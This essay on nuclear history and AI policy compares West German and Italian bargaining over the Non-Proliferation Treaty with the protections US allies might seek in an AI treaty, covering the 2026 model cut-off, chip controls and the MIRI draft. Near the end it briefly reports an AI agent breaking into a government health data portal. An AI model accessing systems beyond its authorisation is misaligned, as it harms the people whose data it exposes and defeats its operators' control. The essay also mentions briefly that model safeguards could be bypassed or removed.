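Matthias Kuentzel argues that West Germany never renounced the nuclear option. In his account, a discreet cross-party "nuclear community" wanted as many military options and as much commercial freedom as possible. He claims that parts of the civil programme served to give West Germany the materials for a role in a West European weapons programme and to avoid giving up a German option for good. He thinks Bonn pursued the commercial and military aims together, so he does not treat industry as a cover story.

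Kuentzel's evidence of earlier ambitions is strong. In 1958 the West German, French and Italian defence ministers secretly agreed to produce nuclear weapons together, though the agreement was later suspended. Around that time, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told his cabinet that he wanted European cooperation to lead to German nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. But Adenauer had left office three years before Bonn saw the draft treaty. Kuentzel's sources for the 1960s were interviews with several dozen diplomats and officials, some private papers and a few classified documents. The Foreign Office's files were still closed to him, and he acknowledged that he could not put the official documents he saw in context.

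Lutsch, who worked with Foreign Office files, draws a different conclusion. He writes that West German governments supported the principle of non-proliferation even when they disliked the treaty, and that a national decision over nuclear weapons, or national production of them, was never at issue. For the second point, he cites a remark by the West German defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, to his American counterpart, Melvin Laird, in February 1969. But Schröder had good reason to reassure Laird, and as foreign minister in 1965 he had publicly linked a West German renunciation to a share in a NATO nuclear force.

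American officials were less certain that the military option was irrelevant. The April 1967 briefing paper published by the National Security Archive traced all of Bonn's problems with the treaty to one "unspoken consideration", West German reluctance to give up access to "atomic military power" for all time while Moscow firmly opposed German reunification. The paper also noted that West Germany had forsworn national production of nuclear weapons in 1954. "Access" could therefore include a share in an allied force, and the link with reunification suggests that Bonn valued the option partly as something to trade. A government can want to keep such a bargaining chip without planning to build a bomb. However, the explanation was an American inference about a motive that the paper itself called unspoken.

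Another American paper published by the National Security Archive supports this wider reading of "access". It describes consultations with Bonn as good until autumn 1966, perhaps because Washington had until then insisted on keeping open the option of a multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with jointly controlled nuclear missiles. The serious quarrel began when Washington gave up this option, although West Germany's promise not to produce its own weapons had not changed.

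One of the most persistent objections in Bonn concerned present security more than a future German weapon. In July 1968 Strauß sent Brandt a note that he said came from "French friends". It warned that Moscow might exploit the vague wording of Articles I and II to challenge American nuclear weapons in West Germany and push the country towards neutrality. Schnippenkötter replied that the vagueness reflected a deliberate disagreement between the superpowers. His reply did little to reassure the sceptics, who were still raising the point when parliament debated ratification in 1974.

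The documents show no West German decision in these years to build a bomb, but they do show that many officials wanted to avoid a permanent and unconditional renunciation. Historians disagree about what to call this. Kuentzel argues that Bonn had not renounced the nuclear option at all, because it kept the technical means and a European route open. The foreword to a lecture by the historian Wolfgang Krieger takes a more favourable view, counting West Germany's voluntary acceptance of second-class military status among the foundations of the state. Yet even this account makes the renunciation conditional on the United States continuing to promise nuclear protection through NATO.

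### Albonetti's memorandum

Achille Albonetti headed international affairs at Italy's national nuclear committee. In February 1966, ten months before Rome received the new draft, the Foreign Ministry's director of political affairs, Roberto Gaja, asked him to assess planned American changes to the 1965 text. In *Memo on US NPT Proposal*, Albonetti (1966) called the revised treaty a *patto leonino*, a "lion's bargain" in which one partner takes all the gains. He sent a copy to Giulio Andreotti, the minister of industry.

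Albonetti objected that Italy would accept inferiority in every field of nuclear armament with no guarantee that the nuclear powers would disarm. He also made the familiar commercial complaint that Britain and France would escape inspections. But he gave much of his attention to the freedom that states without nuclear weapons would lose under the treaty. They were still legally free to make such weapons, he wrote, or could at least move closer to a "nuclear option".

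He then listed what such an option required, from a supply of uranium to a power reactor and a plant for separating plutonium. Only the final step, making and assembling the parts of a device, had no civil purpose. A country could therefore develop most of the option as an ordinary energy programme.

In his memorandum, Albonetti thought Fanfani's proposed moratorium, a temporary renunciation of nuclear weapons, would be useful as pressure for disarmament, provided it was short and did not prevent its signatories from pursuing a nuclear option. An interest in fuel or exports cannot explain that condition. He also warned that the draft treaty seemed to rule out a European nuclear force governed by majority vote.

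The memorandum proves that a senior Italian official judged the treaty by its effect on a possible weapon and that the Foreign Ministry had asked for his opinion, but not that ministers agreed with him. Albonetti himself did not recommend an Italian bomb. Nuti's chapter in the volume edited by Bini and Londero recounts that in 1974 Albonetti published a list of the steps towards one but argued for a European force instead.

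### Parity, Europe and a rejected national bomb

On 20 February 1967 the Italian president, Giuseppe Saragat, and senior ministers discussed the new draft in the Supreme Defence Council. According to Fanfani's diary, which Nuti uses, Saragat seemed ready to support a national nuclear weapon. The interior minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani, and the finance minister, Emilio Colombo, opposed this. The council rejected a national option and decided to criticise the treaty sharply and seek substantial changes. The diary gives only Fanfani's impression, and he and Saragat had been rivals for the presidency in 1964. The diary is still the best evidence that Italian leaders considered a bomb of their own and decided against it.

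Italian governments had long preferred a shared weapon. The council had repeatedly concluded that no European NATO country could afford an effective deterrent alone. In June 1966 Moro instructed Fanfani that no disarmament proposal should affect the "collective nuclear projects" Italy supported. Saragat would also have had trouble finding scientists for a national bomb, because Edoardo Amaldi, the country's leading nuclear physicist, and his colleagues had refused to work on military applications since the Second World War.

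Nuti attributes the campaign against the treaty, like Italy's earlier nuclear policy, mainly to the search for parity. Italian diplomats believed that countries with access to nuclear weapons would make NATO's important decisions. In 1958 the ambassador to NATO, Adolfo Alessandrini, wrote that Italy was closer to the "nuclear club" than France because it had agreed to host American missiles. Italy would not own the warheads, so he evidently valued the weapons for the influence they brought. *A Circle of Impossibility* (Pasztor 2018), which draws on Italian diplomatic files, found that Italian politicians had also feared since the late 1950s that the superpowers would reach agreements without the smaller European countries. The NPT was such an agreement, and in May 1967 a Foreign Ministry note complained that the superpowers were behaving as if they could impose a "diktat" on everyone else.

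Fanfani did not want a later generation to accuse him of selling out his country. This fits the same explanation, but it also fits a desire to keep a weapons option, because a time limit would have let that generation decide whether Italy should have nuclear weapons. Nuti suggests that Italy may also have wanted to delay the treaty, since it requested so many changes that it was perhaps secretly hoping the treaty would never be completed.

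Italy kept pressing for civil benefits after the text was final. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *MAE Memorandum, 'Conference of Non-Nuclear Countries'* (1968) lists the Foreign Ministry's aims at the Geneva conference that September. The ministry wanted free access to fuel and equipment, and inspections that covered nuclear material but not whole plants. It also revived Fanfani's plan for the nuclear powers to give up fissile material for peaceful use. The Italian delegation mostly listened during discussions of disarmament.

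Status mattered in these proposals too. Italy wanted a new organisation to provide peaceful explosions, partly because the nuclear powers controlled the IAEA in practice. It also proposed further conferences of non-nuclear states, with a standing committee to work between conferences. The ministry called these states "militarily non-nuclear", a phrase that let Italy regard itself as a nuclear state of another kind. In 1974 Gaja publicly proposed a formal category for countries that could build weapons quickly but refused to do so.

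Italy signed in January 1969, less than two months after a new coalition had made the Socialist Pietro Nenni foreign minister. As in West Germany, the signature followed a change of government rather than a new concession. Ratification took six more years. At first the government could blame the slow safeguards talks between Euratom and the IAEA. But early in 1974, after those talks had produced an agreement, it decided to handle the agreement separately from the NPT. Roberto Ducci, who had succeeded Gaja as director of political affairs, told American diplomats that the agreement would secure Italy's fuel and that the NPT was not urgent. Commercial interest therefore cannot explain why Italy held back from ratifying.

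In a 2017 chapter, Nuti considers whether Italy was using this time to hedge, meaning to improve its nuclear capabilities without deciding to build a weapon. Italy opened a pilot plant at Saluggia in 1970 that could separate plutonium. The navy had sought fuel for its nuclear-powered ship, but this was uranium enriched to only 4.7 per cent, far below weapons grade, and the nuclear committee had offered to place it under Euratom inspection. The Alfa missile, begun in 1971, is harder to explain. It could reportedly carry a one-ton warhead 1,600 kilometres, a costly way to deliver conventional explosives. Tests continued for almost a year after Italy ratified the treaty and stopped in April 1976, for reasons historians have not established.

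Italy's final decision to ratify, after a bitter fight at home, again suggests that status mattered. Italy was promised a "quasi-permanent" seat on the IAEA's board, which Ducci said "more or less compensated" it for accepting a non-nuclear role. Fuel also played a part. In March 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, made nuclear cooperation conditional on ratification, but the Italian cabinet had already agreed in February to send the treaty to parliament. Nuti thinks the decisive reason may have been the risk of alienating Washington to keep a national nuclear option that might have remained theoretical. He calls his explanation tentative because many Italian files were still closed when he wrote in 2011.

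## Would US allies ask for the same protections in an AI treaty?

No international treaty restricts the development or spread of the most capable AI systems, so no US ally has had to bargain over one. But allied governments have reacted to American controls on AI chips and models, and researchers have drafted treaty terms. These allies include Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain, which have AI or chip industries but do not lead in building the most capable systems. Their behaviour in other disputes suggests that they would ask for secure supply and equal treatment, as West Germany and Italy did in 1967, and would care less about an easy way to leave.

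### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might agree on how to report such incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules for AI.

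The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

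These understandings are a long way from a treaty, and at the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But the two leading powers have again started by talking to each other. If their guardrails became a draft treaty, allied governments would be commenting on wording that others had already discussed, as West Germany was in December 1966. They might also have less influence than West Germany did, because Moscow badly wanted it inside the NPT. Beijing would have a similar interest in France or Japan only if it feared that a dangerous model might come from there, or that American companies would move their work there to escape the limits.

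Some allies want a larger role. On 22 September, a few days before the US-Chinese announcement, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to unite wealthy countries around common standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, he would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form his "pact" would take. One person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

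### The cut-off of June 2026

The clearest recent parallel to the fuel dispute of 1967 began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known time the United States has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

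Allied countries had already begun to rely on one of these models, Mythos 5. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Germany, Italy, France, Japan and South Korea, could use it to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure until they lost access without warning.

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Évian in France three days later, and the Europeans asked for access. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the potential of the new technologies should be available to all countries. The preamble of the NPT contains a nearly identical statement about the benefits of nuclear technology. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, appealed to the mutual interest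 of American and European companies.

President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In 1967, a West German utility choosing between an American light-water reactor and a natural-uranium design could have made the same argument about enriched fuel.

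The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes it as a possible way around the American restrictions. The scheme would also create a new kind of discrimination, because a country without trusted status would be worse off than its allied competitors. In 1967 West Germany had likewise asked for both equal treatment and a special status for "civil nuclear powers".

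The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme, and Clubic reports that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. The Free Press Journal reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks after the order and that Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. It is unclear how much allied pressure contributed to the reversal, since more than 120 specialists had also protested to the department in an open letter. The allies received no published guarantee against another cut-off.

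In December von der Leyen still complained that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year. She was speaking in Paris, where Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had brought together eight large European companies that promised to cooperate on AI. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reports that the French developer Mistral AI and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML would build European computing capacity for advanced models, while Siemens, BMW, Airbus and ASML would set up chip-design centres. West Germany had responded similarly to its dependence on American enrichment, by helping to found Urenco. A treaty that capped computing power would threaten these European projects before they were finished.

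### Bargaining over chips and the machines that make them

The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries could each buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

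The tiers divided the European Union, with Germany, Italy and eight other members in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, outside it. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limitations. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule also affected companies from the top tier, since a cloud provider based in an allied country could get general permission to build abroad only if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries.

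The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The official justification therefore included allied complaints, but Nvidia, the main American chip designer, had also campaigned against the rule. The episode shows that European institutions will object to unequal treatment even when the largest member states are among the favoured countries.

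US allies were the suppliers in the dispute over chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon supply other essential tools. After the United States restricted its own exports to China in October 2022, it pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch controls on some older lithography machines followed in September.

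Both governments enacted the restrictions as national rules that did not name China, and each kept the power to decide on individual licences. The Dutch later defended this power. In October 2023 the United States began requiring US licences for two ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover, and in September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing them itself. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment that December, it exempted countries with comparable rules, including the Netherlands and Japan.

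The Dutch and Japanese accepted most of the American request to limit exports of chipmaking machines but wanted to apply the limits themselves, much as West Germany stated in 1969 that it would decide for itself which exports required safeguards. They also had an interest in moving together, since a rule that bound only ASML could have helped Nikon, which competes with it in older types of machine. In treaty negotiations, both governments would probably support limits on exports to countries outside the treaty, provided that their own officials issued the licences and competitors faced the same limits.

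### Europe's reluctance to bind its own developers

European governments have resisted even the EU's own AI rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many tasks. They preferred codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

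The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final act imposes documentation requirements on developers of general-purpose models, which are lighter for many open-source models. It adds testing and security requirements for models that pose systemic risk. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research and AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. West Germany asked for a similar protection for research in 1967. The military exemption would be much harder to include in a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI.

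The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 more directly raised the question of who sets the rules. It extends Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and commits its signatories to protect sensitive technologies. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain signed at once.

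EU governments hesitated, objecting to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). West German officials had similarly feared that vague wording in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let others interfere with their laboratories and exports. The Commission had not signed when the declaration appeared, though the Italian press expected it to join within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

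Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that the declaration is not binding and guarantees Europe no share in chip production, data centres or AI models. Europeans might therefore have to coordinate restrictions without any equivalent assurance of access. The clause on access is in the opening recitals, like the reference to by-products in the NPT, so a government that loses access could cite the clause but not enforce it.

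### What draft treaties offer

The most detailed draft comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. They would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities.

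The MIRI draft permits a fairly broad range of civil uses. It preserves access to current AI applications that its drafters consider safe, and the treaty's agency could approve exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But a company that wanted to train a larger medical model would have to apply for an exception, which the agency could refuse. Under Article IV of the NPT, by contrast, a state needs no international body's permission to build a reactor.

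The treaty would have no fixed expiry date and would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. A party could withdraw under the NPT's supreme-interests formula, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the agency confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. These terms are much more restrictive than those in Article X.1 of the NPT, because a state that withdrew this way would gain little freedom to do what the treaty prohibited.

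Two earlier proposals say more about sharing benefits. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows the idea behind the American Atoms for Peace programme. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries that accept the same rules, and work together to stop outsiders from undermining these efforts. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposes a joint international laboratory to develop safer systems. It also aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, to give governments time to build institutions. Italy's president had suggested the same period for the NPT, but because Italy wanted a date on which it could leave.

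Many governments would welcome such a share. Brookings reports that more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups prioritized safety. Developing countries took a similar position in the NPT negotiations, and they could again give allied industrial states the votes for a clause on access. The interests of developing countries and these allies would overlap only partly, since a German or Japanese company would want to sell AI services as well as receive them.

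### Five clauses and their nearest counterparts

The column on allied requests is inference, and the fuel letters were separate from the NPT itself.

| NPT provision | Nearest AI counterpart | What allies would probably request | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination in peaceful use | One limit on training for all countries | The same limits and inspections for American and Chinese companies | The leaders could keep models trained before the limit |
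| American fuel letters of 1967 | Licences for chips and access to hosted models | A written promise against sudden cut-offs | A hosted model can stop within minutes |
| Explosion services under Article V | Supervised use of models too dangerous to release | Access for all parties at a reasonable price | Customers already want the service |
| Decision after 25 years under Article X.2 | Regular review of the technical limits | A vote on every important change | The limits might need changing within a few years |
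| Withdrawal on three months' notice under Article X.1 | Freedom to resume prohibited training | A right to leave if promised access ends | Training could take about a month |

### Equal limits, unequal starting points

A limit on computing power could be less discriminatory than the NPT. The MIRI draft would apply the same limit to everyone, including the United States and China. But if current models remained in use, American and Chinese companies would keep large models that companies elsewhere could no longer train. The date the limit took effect would then separate countries with such models from those without, much as the NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967 separates nuclear-weapon states from the rest. France, which qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, would be among the countries without such models.

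The limit would also be strict for European developers. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so Mistral could no longer legally train models on a scale that European law now permits with extra precautions. An allied government could ask for a higher limit, but the Americans and Chinese would benefit from that too. It could ask them to delete their largest models, but inspectors could hardly prove that no copy survived on an ordinary storage drive. The government would probably settle for access to those models, which would make it more dependent on the supplier.

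Inspections would reach far into allied industry, because a university or a medium-sized manufacturer could afford sixteen H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2024. Companies would worry that inspectors might see their code or their customers' data. In 1968 Italy wanted inspectors to follow nuclear material without examining whole plants. The AI equivalent would be to verify how much computing a chip does, and for what general purpose, without revealing the program. Allied governments would very likely ask for such methods. They would also very likely ask for equal inspection of American data centres, much as Bonn had objected to France's exemption.

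### Chips and models instead of fuel

A power station can keep running for months on the fuel already in its reactor, and a data centre can use its chips for years after deliveries stop. A customer of a hosted model has no such reserve, because the model runs on the provider's computers. An assurance about chips would therefore resemble the fuel letters, but one about hosted models would need to cover sudden interruptions as well as future supply.

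A letter about AI would probably contain the same kinds of conditions as Rusk's letter on fuel, plus one for national security. That condition would seriously weaken the letter, because national security was the reason for the cut-off in June 2026. To be useful, the letter would have to limit the condition, for example by guaranteeing a notice period or letting existing users continue while the two governments consulted.

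American policy on data centres adds to the uncertainty. In November 2026 Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build them outside the United States. If he enforced this, allied customers might depend on computers outside their own governments' control. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department had also just restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Allied countries that rent computing power to foreign customers would want to know which customers a treaty allowed them to serve, much as Siemens and AEG had needed clarity about reactor exports.

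US allies today have more to offer in return for protections than West Germany had. The United States needs ASML's machines, Japanese equipment and South Korean memory to produce AI chips, and a treaty that tracked chips from the factory would need these countries' cooperation. In 1967 West Germany could delay the NPT but could not withhold anything the American nuclear industry needed. The Dutch and Japanese governments could make their help conditional on access, although a threat to stop exports would also hurt their own companies.

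### Supervised access as a new Article V

A hosted AI model works much like the explosion service promised in Article V, because the supplier keeps control of the technology. The customer sends a request and gets the result, but the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A customer who had the weights could run the model unsupervised and remove its restrictions.

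Supervised access would be more useful to allies than Article V was, because demand already exists. Organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos 5 within days of its release, and they would complain as soon as a supplier broke its promise. Allied governments could borrow other terms from Article V, including non-discrimination and a charge that excludes research costs. American companies would probably resist the pricing rule because they have to recover their training costs, whereas the nuclear laboratories had public budgets.

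Supervision is also harder for AI than for nuclear excavation. An observer at an excavation would have had one device to watch at a known place and time, whereas an AI provider has to recognise the few requests that would help an attacker among what may be millions a day. The June order reflected this problem. According to the National Law Review, the American government was concerned about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. An access clause would therefore need a rule for safeguard failures. Otherwise, the supplier could suspend the service whenever someone found a weakness.

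### Reviews measured in years, notice measured in training runs

A single decision after 25 years would come too late for AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run at the treaty's limit could match one that uses about 180 times as much computing power today. A ban on some research would slow this progress, but the parties would probably still have to lower the limit from time to time.

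A treaty limiting AI compute would create a conflict that the NPT avoided. If amendments bound only the states that ratified them, as in the NPT, the limit would be unworkable, because each country could keep the old limit while others adopted a lower one. But a government that let an international agency change the limit would be accepting future restrictions on its industry without knowing what they would be. Allies would therefore probably bargain harder over who changes the limit than over when the treaty ends. They might ask for a vote weighted in favour of countries with AI industries, or for a guaranteed delay before each change.

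A state that withdrew might soon be able to build what the treaty forbids. With 100,000 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could reach the limit in the MIRI draft in about seven hours and complete a run 100 times larger in about 29 days. Finding skilled staff, gathering data and recovering from failed attempts would add time, but the state could do much of the preparation while it was still a member. Rusk's warning about "eight-month pregnancies" would therefore apply to AI too, and the final step would take much less time than it would for a nuclear weapon.

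Three months' notice would still give other governments time to negotiate or impose sanctions, if inspectors stayed until the notice period ended. The withdrawing country would then keep its chips, much as a state leaving the NPT can keep a reactor. The treaty could require suppliers to make chips that can be disabled remotely. Macron's complaint about sudden shut-offs suggests that allies would dislike this, because a supplier could also disable their chips during a trade dispute.

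Most allied AI states could not hope to overtake the United States or China by leaving the treaty, so a short notice period would be worth little to them commercially. But they might want to state publicly what their membership depended on, as West Germany did in 1969 when it cited NATO's protection. A government today could declare that it accepted limits on training because it had reliable access to advanced models and to help against AI attacks. If that access ended, the government could argue that its supreme interests were in danger.

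### Reasons to doubt the parallel

The NPT could protect civil nuclear energy because a reactor is not a bomb, but AI has no equally clear line between civil and dangerous systems. According to the National Law Review, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. A hospital or bank may therefore want to use the same product that a treaty tries to control. In this respect, advanced AI is less like a reactor than like a civil nuclear explosive, which nobody could distinguish from a weapon. A right to "peaceful use" modelled on Article IV would either permit the dangerous systems or leave out the most useful civil ones.

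The objection is weaker for specialised systems. A model that reads medical scans or steers a car can be useful without being able to write malicious software. German and Japanese manufacturers need many such systems, so a list of permitted fields could protect a large part of their business. The list would not help Mistral, which sells general-purpose models.

Commercial rivalry is also more direct than it was in 1967. American and German companies competed to sell reactors, but the NPT banned a product that neither sold. An AI treaty could ban the next version of the main product that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral sell. Allied governments might suspect that the leaders wanted to freeze the market while they were ahead, much as Italian officials suspected the superpowers of protecting their rank. They might then refuse the kind of treaty that West Germany, in a similar position,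 reluctantly accepted. But American companies would gain less from a freeze than this suspicion implies, because they would also lose the chance to sell better models.

Many allies may instead want the treaty to be strict. A country that cannot train the largest models loses little when everyone stops, and it gains protection from other countries' accidents. In 2026, for example, Australia said that an agent built by OpenAI had broken into a government health data portal, VOA reports. The September call for mandatory testing came from governments that mostly regulate or buy frontier AI rather than develop it. Such governments would use their influence to bind the United States and China, and would worry that easy withdrawal might let one of them escape the treaty's limits.

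West Germany and Italy also demanded more from the leading powers, chiefly progress on nuclear disarmament, while asking for freedom for themselves. US allies could do both in negotiating an AI treaty. Their positions would probably differ according to what they have to lose. France would have the strongest reason to protect its own developer, the Netherlands and Japan would concentrate on export licences, and an ally with few AI companies might ask only for access and strict inspections. These differences would matter much less if a draft treaty let American and Chinese companies keep working above a limit that bound everyone else. The allies would then share a grievance very similar to the one West Germany and Italy had in 1967.
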